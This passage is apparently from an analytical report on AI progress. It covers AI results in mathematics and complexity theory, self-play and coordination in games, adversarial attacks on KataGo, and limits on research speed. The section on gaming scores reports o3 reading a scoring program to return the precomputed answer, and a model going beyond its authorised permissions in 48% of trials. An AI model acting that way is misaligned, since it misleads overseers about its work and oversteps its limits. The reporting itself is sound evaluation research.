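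FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, measured part of the change. Its hardest level, Tier 4, began with 50 problems, and the mathematicians who wrote them typically spent several weeks researching each one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a model submits a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point, however the model reached it.

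*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) puts the best score at FrontierMath Tier 4's launch in July 2025 at about 5%. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, a difference of less than one problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the later result for GPT-5 Pro.

| Version of Tier 4 | Model | Score |
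|---|---|---|
| Original | o4-mini | 6.3% |
| Original | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Corrected, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| Corrected, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% |
| Corrected, June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The corrected version fixed 12 problems and removed 7, so the early and late scores are not strictly comparable. But even if o4-mini had lost credit on all 19 faulty problems, that would account for 38 percentage points of a rise of more than 90. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to some of the problems. That can't explain the result for Claude Fable 5, because its maker, Anthropic, has no such access.

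The writers of FrontierMath problems already know the answers, but in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic settled a question about 3-SAT that had been open since 1999. 3-SAT is the problem of making a set of conditions true together, where each condition has a form like "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables, although checking any one of them is quick. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that for some constant *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps to solve 3-SAT. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems were hard too.

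OpenAI's model found a method whose running time is, leaving aside smaller factors,

2^( C · n · log log n / √log n )

where C is a constant. As *n* grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any *c*. That refutes the hypothesis, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens, or roughly 10 million words. Both companies produced Lean versions, and within days the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted simpler proofs.

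The new algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best bound tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the about 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't affect the refutation, because the hypothesis was about how running time grows as inputs get arbitrarily large.

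A month later, the two companies proved VP ≠ VNP within four hours of each other. The question concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, or matrix. For a two-by-two matrix with rows *a, b* and *c, d*, they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The number of terms grows quickly with the size of the matrix. Written out in full, a 20-by-20 determinant or permanent has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The minus signs in the determinant let terms cancel, which makes a fast method possible. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the proof of this conjecture the most important result in computational complexity of the year so far.

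Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* matrix takes at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) operations, ignoring constants. A polynomial-time method takes about nᵏ = 2^(k log n) operations for some fixed *k*. Since (log n)^(4/3) exceeds k log n once log n exceeds k³, no polynomial number of operations is enough. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proof has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both bounds are still far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method takes.

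An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had appeared earlier in November. The day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows essentially as n^(9/4). In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had never expected a lower bound of this kind to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check can also be solved quickly, remains open.

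AI still fails on most open problems. On 6 October OpenAI released manuscripts with solutions to 372 of them, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that this was under 10% of the problems it had tried. If the percentage refers to the same 372, OpenAI's models had tried more than 3,700. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ran a controlled test of five models on 68 open problems that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. Each model had to prove or disprove the problems in Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four solved none.

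### How much the proof checker explains

These results extend the successes well beyond board games. Mathematics has no opponent and no fixed set of positions, and a proof may need an idea that isn't in the problem statement. But the rules of inference are known and a failed proof uses only computing time, so mathematics meets all three of the conditions that made Go easy. The results support the weak version of the objection, that progress slows as the conditions fail, and they extend fast progress from games to much of mathematics.

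The results in mathematics, together with those for MuZero and EfficientZero, suggest that automatic scoring mattered most of the three conditions. The mathematics results alone can't establish this, and an experiment that removed only the scoring would give stronger evidence.

A perfect checker is also not enough to produce results like these. Lean dates from 2013, and there were proof checkers decades earlier. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls that in 2022 he still thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs and verifying them. Less than five years later, models were finding the proofs themselves. The change came from the networks, the training and the amount of computing, as it had with Go before 2017.

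Lean's role in the discoveries is also uncertain. Many of OpenAI's October papers came without Lean proofs, which suggests its models found at least some of the arguments in ordinary mathematical language first. In that case, Lean made the finished results trustworthy but may not have guided the search. The models could have gained their skill earlier, from training on many problems with checkable answers.

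Translating a proof into Lean can take a great deal of work. In an example from Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), the main argument was fairly easy to formalise. The harder part was proving that a computer can carry out a few simple operations in a reasonable time, a fact so obvious that the original proof left it out. The post listed an OpenAI result about computer memory among the results without a Lean proof, but OpenAI had released one before the post was published.

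Lean also can't determine whether the formal theorem matches the intended one. A missing assumption or an altered definition could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would still accept every step. Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof has 73,000 lines of Lean, and 新智元 points out that a person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is much less work than reading the whole proof. Szeider made this comparison for OpenAI's result on 3-SAT and found that the Lean statement correctly expressed the result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

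### When a system games its score

Reward gaming, also called reward hacking, happens when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. The robot that tipped over a red block to raise the block's bottom face is one example.

On hard tasks, even a checker with a small error rate can pass more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts are right, and the checker passes all of these but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones will pass, so only about one in six of the attempts that pass is right. Generating more attempts does not improve that share, and training on the attempts that pass makes the undetected mistakes more common.

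METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers of open-source projects review AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests of a standard benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It reported in March 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected about half of them. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Most of the changes were probably honest attempts at the task, but the tests checked only whether the code behaved correctly in certain cases. The maintainers also cared about whether it was readable, fitted the rest of the project and left other features working.

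OpenAI's o3 model found shortcuts that looked more deliberate. In June 2025 METR reported that o3 had gamed the score in about 30% of 128 attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks. In one attempt at a task to speed up a calculation, o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program for the correct answer, which that program had already computed, and returned it. On another set of tasks, where models usually could not see how the scoring worked, the rate was below 1%. Hiding the scoring code seems to help, although the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways.

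Answer keys in mathematics have a similar weakness. A model can work out the first few cases of a problem, guess a pattern and submit the right number without working out why it is right. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. According to henry, he said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. Both earn the same point if the number is right. Lean would reject the guess, but a proof that passes Lean can still be nearly unreadable. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) reports that mathematicians complained about how badly OpenAI's October papers were written. A score for correctness alone does not reward clear writing.

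Developers can add tests, hide them from the model and have people inspect a sample of the passes. This may take hours in software, but in medicine it can take years to learn that a convenient measure was the wrong one. Developers can also test directly for unwanted shortcuts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on one kind of shortcut, but the evaluation covers only the boundaries its designers thought to include.

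## Other players: why self-play is safest in two-player zero-sum games

Go suits self-play partly because it has exactly two players, and one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, a program that has only played against itself can be ready for any opponent. Few dealings between people work this way. Drivers, colleagues, buyers and sellers all benefit from coordinating with one another, and a program that practises only with its own copies can learn habits that nobody else shares.

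### The minimax guarantee

Game theorists call a game like Go a two-player zero-sum game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value *v*, which satisfies

max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of u(x, y) ] = v

The players' strategies, x and y, may include random choices, and u(x, y) is the first player's average winnings. On the left, the first player commits to a strategy, and the second player then picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player commits first. Because the two sides are equal, the first player has an equilibrium strategy that earns at least *v* on average against every possible opponent. In a balanced game *v* is 0, so a player who follows this strategy does not lose on average. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin,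 Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the success of self-play without human data in chess, Go and poker to this fact.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the guarantee holds. Suppose a win pays 1, a loss costs 1, and the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. The average winnings from each choice are:

- Rock: s − p
- Paper: r − s
- Scissors: p − r

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, a player who makes each choice a third of the time breaks even on average whatever the opponent does. An opponent can exploit any other mix. For example, a player who chooses rock half the time and the others a quarter each loses an average of 0.25 points a round to someone who always plays paper. The equal mix is safe, but it doesn't take advantage of mistakes, so it still only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock.

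The guarantee also covers programs from separate training runs. Suppose each run finds an equilibrium strategy, perhaps a different one. The first program earns at least *v* against any opponent, and no opponent can earn more than *v* against the second, so the first earns exactly *v* when they play each other.

Self-play does not always find an equilibrium. A program that trains only to beat its latest copy can cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player instead plays the best response to the average of all the opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, that average converges to playing each move a third of the time.

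### Which side of the road

Now suppose two drivers each choose the left or the right side of the road. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. A program trained by self-play soon settles on one side and scores a perfect 1 with its own copies. Chance early in training decides which side. Two programs from separate runs therefore match only half the time, although each is perfect by its own measure. With *k* equally good conventions, the chance of a match is

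k × (1/k)² = 1/k

Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. But a program that learned one convention through self-play will crash into a program that learned the other. More self-play doesn't help, because neither program has any mistakes left to correct when it plays copies of itself.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a version with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9, so self-play settles on one of the nine. A partner from another self-play run chooses the same lever one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. The best choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both players can single out.

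Their method, other-play, finds that lever by shuffling the partner's labels in every practice game, so the two copies can't privately settle on one of the identical levers. It works only for differences the designers know to be arbitrary.

### Poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2

Hidden information doesn't remove the minimax guarantee. In two-player poker each player's cards are secret, but one player still wins what the other loses. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus played four professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em over 20 days in January 2017 and finished $1.7 million ahead, according to Quanta Magazine. Libratus relied on counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays itself repeatedly and shifts towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. Irpan points out that it did not use deep reinforcement learning.

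Brown and Sandholm later achieved superhuman play in six-player poker, where the guarantee no longer applies, so self-play can succeed without it. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) connects good performance against new opponents to how nearly a game splits into separate two-player contests. Self-play may work well in poker because the players mostly compete and have little reason to help each other.

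In early 2018, AI had not yet mastered StarCraft II, a video game in which players command armies across a map they can only partly see. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in 2019, but its self-play started from a network trained to imitate human games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) attributes such use of human data to the enormous number of possible actions, which makes it hard to find a sensible one by random trial. Two-player StarCraft II is zero-sum, so AlphaStar needed human games to find good moves, not to learn how to coordinate with partners.

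For Dota 2, OpenAI relied on carefully designed intermediate rewards and a huge amount of play. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of training on batches of about 2 million frames every two seconds. At that rate, the system would process the 20 billion frames that MuZero used for each Atari game in less than six hours. The finished system, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions, Team OG, on 13 April 2019.

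Dota 2 has five players on each side, but one program controlled all five members of its team, and they shared all their information. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) note that this makes the game equivalent to one with two players. The program could therefore beat Team OG without having to coordinate with a human teammate.

### Laser tag and Hanabi

Problems appeared in much simpler games when the players' interests were not exactly opposed. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of programs to play laser tag in a small grid world. A player earned one point for tagging the other, who lost none. The researchers repeated the training from different random starts, then paired players from different runs. The pair's total reward fell by 34.2% on the simplest map, and by 62.5% and 71.7% on two maps where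 players could see less. In an apple-collecting game where neither player depended much on the other, it fell by only 0.3%.

The programs had new partners but played under the same rules and scoring. Lanctot and colleagues reduced the losses to between 5.5% and 15% by training each program against a mixture of earlier strategies instead of a single partner.

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, depends even more on shared habits. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and must play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A hint can reveal which of a partner's cards are blue, or which are 3s. Hints are limited, so good players also agree on what a hint implies, such as that a hint about blue might mean "play this now".

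*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that programs scoring 20 or more with copies of themselves did far worse with separately trained partners, and some scored essentially zero. In one run, a colour hint meant that the fourth card was safe to discard. In another, the choice of colour indicated which card to play. Each convention worked well when both players used it, but failed when one player used the first and the other used the second.

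Hu and colleagues measured the gap for several training methods. Each run used a different random start or a somewhat different network.

| Training method | Score with its own copy | Score with partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

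In the prediction task, the program had to predict whether each card was playable, safe to discard or unknown, which encouraged it to rely on the literal meaning of the hints. For other-play, the team shuffled the colours, since swapping red with blue leaves the game unchanged. All four methods look equally good if each program is tested only with a copy of itself.

They then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two programs. With the other-play program, people averaged 15.75 and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With a leading self-play program, they averaged 9.15 and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play program scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random start, so playing well with separately trained programs doesn't guarantee playing well with people.

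### Diplomacy

Diplomacy combines competition with a need for allies. Seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from their moves.

In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta (then Facebook) introduced DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy without human data. In a two-player version, France against Austria, it scored 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. This version uses the same map as the full game and sometimes allows more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, so DORA could handle the game's complexity.

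With seven players, DORA's results depended on who the other players were. An equal share of the points would be 14.3%. A single DORA among six copies of SearchBot, which learned from human games, scored 11%, while a single SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. A single DORA among six copies from another training run scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which run supplied the single player.

DORA had found a strong way to play, but other players couldn't coordinate with it. An army can support an ally's attack only if its order names exactly the move the ally makes. If two attacks are equally promising, a group can settle on either, but a newcomer who expects the other attack will support a move that never happens.

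It seems natural to start with a program that imitates people and then improve it by self-play, as AlphaStar did. In Diplomacy this wasn't enough, because the program drifted away from human play as training went on. For a later program, Diplodocus, the team added a penalty for departing from human behaviour. If τ(a) is the probability that a network trained on human games gives to action *a*, and Q(a) is the action's estimated value, planning settles on roughly

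π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

Suppose one move is worth 0.28 and people choose it 60% of the time, while another is worth 0.30 but people choose it only 1% of the time. With λ at 0.1, the program is about 50 times as likely to make the common move as the better one. With λ at 0.0001, it almost always makes the better one. Diplodocus modelled the other players with various values of λ in this range, but after the first turn it used 0.0001 for itself. It therefore predicted that the others would play more or less like people, while choosing its own moves mainly for their results.

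Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one program in each game. The two versions ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. The error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. A method similar to DORA's had beaten experts when there were only two players, so weak planning does not explain DORA's low rank.

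### Holes in superhuman Go programs

Even in a two-player zero-sum game, the guarantee covers only a program that plays an exact equilibrium, and no program does so in a game as large as Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, a freely available program trained much like AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

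The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, while stones that human players would call dead still counted under the Tromp-Taylor rules. That win arguably depended on the scoring. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary, which exploited a mistake in the play itself. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before the capture.

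Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour. Human amateurs could beat the adversary, so it wasn't winning by being better at Go overall. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer.

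KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of practice games from ring positions. The old attack soon stopped working, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attacks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They also tested two defences of their own.

| Defence | Best result for an attacker | Positions KataGo-style program searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from known attack positions | Won 56% | 65,536 |
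| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | Won 42% | 65,536 |
| A different kind of neural network (a vision transformer) | Won 78% | 65,536 |

Attackers did even better when the defending programs searched less. A newly trained attacker won 81% of games against the program with nine rounds of defence when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The defences made attacks harder but still possible. Most of the successful attacks still used some form of ring, which amateurs can easily learn to handle.

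Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly responsible. An opponent with the same strengths and blind spots gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. Training against a varied population of opponents might help, though it takes more computing.

The same gap between strength and safety appears elsewhere. DORA beat top human players at two-player Diplomacy, but a program trained to exploit it won 90.5% of the time. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents for a digital card game were closely matched head to head but 28 points apart against a learner trained to beat them. It tested each agent's defence only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even with a correct score after every game, a program learns only whether it beat that opponent, not whether another opponent could beat it.

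### Simulated people

A program can simulate the rules of an interaction without simulating the people in it. DORA had a perfect simulator of Diplomacy, but the rules don't determine which of several good plans people will choose. That information has to come from people, either directly or through a model of their behaviour.

Like any learned model, a model of people has errors that a program trained against it can exploit. In the Diplomacy tournament, BRBot, a program trained against fixed imitations of human players, scored an average of 23%, compared with 27% and 26% for the two versions of Diplodocus. That difference is within the margin of error, but in a larger set of games among programs, BRBot scored 18% and the Diplodocus versions scored 28% and 29%. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the imitations made bad mistakes more often than people do, and that BRBot had learned to rely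 on them.

Even so, models of people can be very useful. In a 2021 Hanabi contest at Johns Hopkins University, seven programs played with 21 people they had never played with before. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* describes the winner, Cyclone, which trained on models of human decisions. Cyclone averaged 16.5 points, 4 more than the previous best program with human partners.

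Language models start with an advantage in communicating with people because they learn English and many other human habits from text. A program that invented its own way of communicating through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English. In 2018 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, suggested that dialogue systems might train by talking to themselves. The Diplomacy results suggest that two copies trained this way could drift towards phrases and assumptions that work only between them, unless something keeps them close to human usage.

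*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests language-model agents on coordination problems, including Hanabi and a tiny version of it with two equally good conventions and a safe fallback. Another task permutes the signals, which should make it harder for agents to rely on the signals' usual meanings. These tests distinguish an agent's knowledge of common human conventions from its ability to work out a new one with a stranger.

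Developers can also have one model play the user while another learns to help. Suppose a customer-service system practises with simulated customers who accept any polite explanation. It may learn to explain politely instead of fixing the problem, and its score will keep rising even though real customers would complain or leave. The preferences of a whole market are even harder to simulate.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly evaluate programs with imitations of human players because tests with people are expensive. It therefore checks which individual conventions the imitations preserve. This check needs records of how real people play, and new records whenever their habits change, so it cannot run as fast as self-play.

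## How much more intelligence helps when experiments are slow

According to step 5 of the objection, slow data will hold back any intelligence, however it learns. A mind that could master chess from three games would still have to wait for cells to divide or for a drug to take effect. How much the waiting matters depends on the task.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejected two extreme predictions: that such AI would transform the world within days, and that missing data and social obstacles would leave it with almost nothing to add.

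To find an answer in between, he borrowed an idea from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from a little more of it while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei proposed asking the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with this task, and how soon? He listed five things that may run short first:

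- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machines work at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people all slow things down.
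- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Most of these limits, apart from physical laws, weaken with time. Intelligence can't produce collider data this year, but it could help build a better collider. Amodei therefore expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first and less as it finds ways around them.

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He points out that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic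 scenario*, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because he gives more weight to human failings and to existing laws and institutions.

### The speed-up formula

Suppose that thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time, and that thinking becomes *s* times as fast. If nothing else changes, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run when they can speed up only part of it.

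Take an illustrative drug programme that lasts ten years, with three years of thinking and seven years of trials, so that *p* is 0.3.

| Speed of thought | Length of programme | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 years | 1 |
| 10 times human | 7.3 years | 1.37 |
| 1,000 times human | 7 years and 1 day | 1.43 |
| Infinite | 7 years | 1.43 |

The first tenfold increase in thinking speed provides almost all of the possible gain, and no further increase can shorten the programme to less than seven years.

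The formula also gives the value of *p* that more optimistic guesses require. In 2017 Yudkowsky suggested that thinking 1,000 times faster might speed up research 50 times, which requires *p* to be about 98%. Amodei's tenfold gain in biology requires *p* to be at least 90%, even with infinitely fast thought.

But the formula describes a single project. A hundred drug programmes running side by side would also take seven years, if there were enough laboratories and patients. This helps explain why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years' progress in one. He expects an unavoidable delay, because experiments take time and some have to follow others, but he thinks a great deal of work could happen in parallel in that time.

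Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used laboratories' opening hours as evidence about *p*. He reasoned that if a laboratory closes overnight so its staff can sleep, its research must be limited mainly by how fast they think, not by its instruments. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators. Since most laboratories do close, he concluded that instruments are not the main limit on most research. This conclusion is too hasty for biology, where cells keep growing in incubators overnight. It also applies only at human speed, since researchers who thought 1,000 times faster would spend much more of their time waiting for equipment.

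Yudkowsky compared the effect of this waiting on takeoff to the effect of late neutrons in a nuclear reactor. In the first reactor, in 1942, about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, and the reaction needed them to keep growing, so it doubled only every two minutes. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same growth per generation, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. He thought building new instruments might slow takeoff in a similar way, but suspected that the total delay would not look very long from the outside.

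### A weak drug and a chaotic forecast

Even a perfect reasoner needs many patients to detect a small effect. Suppose that 50% of patients recover on the standard drug and 52% on a new one. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the recovery rates are *a* and *b*, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

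people, where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. For 50% and 52%, the answer is about 9,800. The number falls quickly as the drug gets better:

| Recovery on the new drug | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 52% | 9,800 |
| 55% | 1,560 |
| 60% | 380 |
| 70% | 90 |

As with the coin that lands heads 73% of the time, a cleverer analyst can't reduce these numbers by studying the same list of recoveries more closely. According to Amodei, a main reason trials are slow is that most new treatments work only slightly better than old ones, so researchers need very large studies to measure the benefit.

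Chaos imposes a different kind of limit. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error e₀ that grows at a rate λ, it stays within a tolerable error ε for a time

T = ln(ε / e₀) / λ

Measuring the starting point ten times more accurately adds 2.3/λ to this time, which is how long the error takes to double about 3.3 times. The gain is the same however accurate the old measurements were. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that errors in AI weather models double about every 33 to 37 hours. At that rate, each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds 4.6 to 5.1 days. Extending a forecast from 10 days to 30 would take measurements about 13,000 times more accurate.

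Improving the model has a similarly small effect. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) considers forecasts of chaotic systems that start from perfect measurements. Even if the model's error falls from one part in 100 to one part in 10 million, the forecast lasts only about ten characteristic times, each being the time an error takes to grow 2.7-fold.

Small errors may limit forecasts even more in the real atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that in physics-based models the smallest errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Through this butterfly effect, small-scale motions disturb larger ones, so each further improvement in measurement extends forecasts by less than the one before. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites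 a 2019 estimate by Zhang and colleagues that cutting the starting error of current forecasts tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, accept that fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with a shopping trip that takes three hours, two on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, most of which is spent in the shop.

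They object to treating the slow part as fixed. A shopper can't shorten the trip to the shop by thinking, but a scientist can often think of a way to need less experimenting. They describe six ways to do this, each of which depends on something that thought alone may not provide.

| Way of saving time | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Find the answer in old observations | The records contain the answer |
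| Find a faster test that is equally reliable | Evidence that the fast test agrees with the slow one |
| Run many quick, rough tests at once | The tests don't all make the same mistake |
| Test several things at once and untangle the results | The effects leave distinguishable traces |
| Build equipment that runs experiments faster | Time and materials to build it |
| Build something that works whichever guess is right | The right answer is among the guesses |

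Running more tests in parallel can reduce waiting, up to a point, and good planning keeps down the number of tests. Suppose a biologist wants the lowest dose that kills a type of cell, with 1,024 possible answers and tests that each take a month. Testing the middle dose and then halving the range each time takes ten tests and ten months. Testing 31 evenly spaced doses in the first month, then 31 more within the remaining range in the second, takes 62 tests but only two months. Finding the answer in one month takes 1,023 simultaneous tests.

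Rough tests can also replace a precise one if their errors are independent. Averaging 100 such tests reduces a typical error of 10 units to 1. But if every test reads 3 units too high, the average will still be 3 units too high, even over a million tests.

If these methods make the rest of the project *r* times as fast, the formula becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − p)/r + p/s)

If the drug programme's trials took two years instead of seven and thinking were nearly instant, the programme would be five times as fast as it was originally. With seven years of trials, near-instant thinking would make it only 1.43 times as fast. Once thinking is fast, nearly all further gains come from *r*.

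Yudkowsky and Soares add that fast thinkers would notice what was holding them up and work on it. For example, an AI might order a single bacterium that makes every drug it wants to test, instead of ordering the drugs one at a time. The plan makes sense, but someone would still have to make the bacterium and check that it worked.

### General relativity, the genome and space probes

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is Einstein's theory of general relativity. Astronomers tested it by photographing stars near the Sun during the eclipse of May 1919, and found that the Sun's gravity bent the starlight as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares say the wait for this test was eight years, but Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. They argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity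 in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit is a good example of old data taking the place of a new experiment. But the anomaly in the orbit amounts to about a hundredth of a degree per century, and astronomers found it only by combining many years of precise telescope observations. Einstein needed little new evidence because other people had already done the slow work of collecting data, as biologists had for AlphaFold.

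The Human Genome Project is weaker evidence. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the final two years using improved methods and equipment. Those two years show that better instruments can speed up the work a lot. But the project as a whole went only about 1.15 times faster than planned (15/13), because developing the better methods took most of the time, and a second genome would have gone much faster.

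People often use more trials than they need, as space probes show. Software engineers can fix mistakes easily, so they release unfinished programs and repair them later. Engineers who build a probe may get only one attempt, so they check the design at length and include instruments that they can later use for experiments nobody has thought of yet. They can do this because the physics of rockets and orbits is well understood. But they send probes to other planets to collect data that nobody on Earth could work out by thinking.

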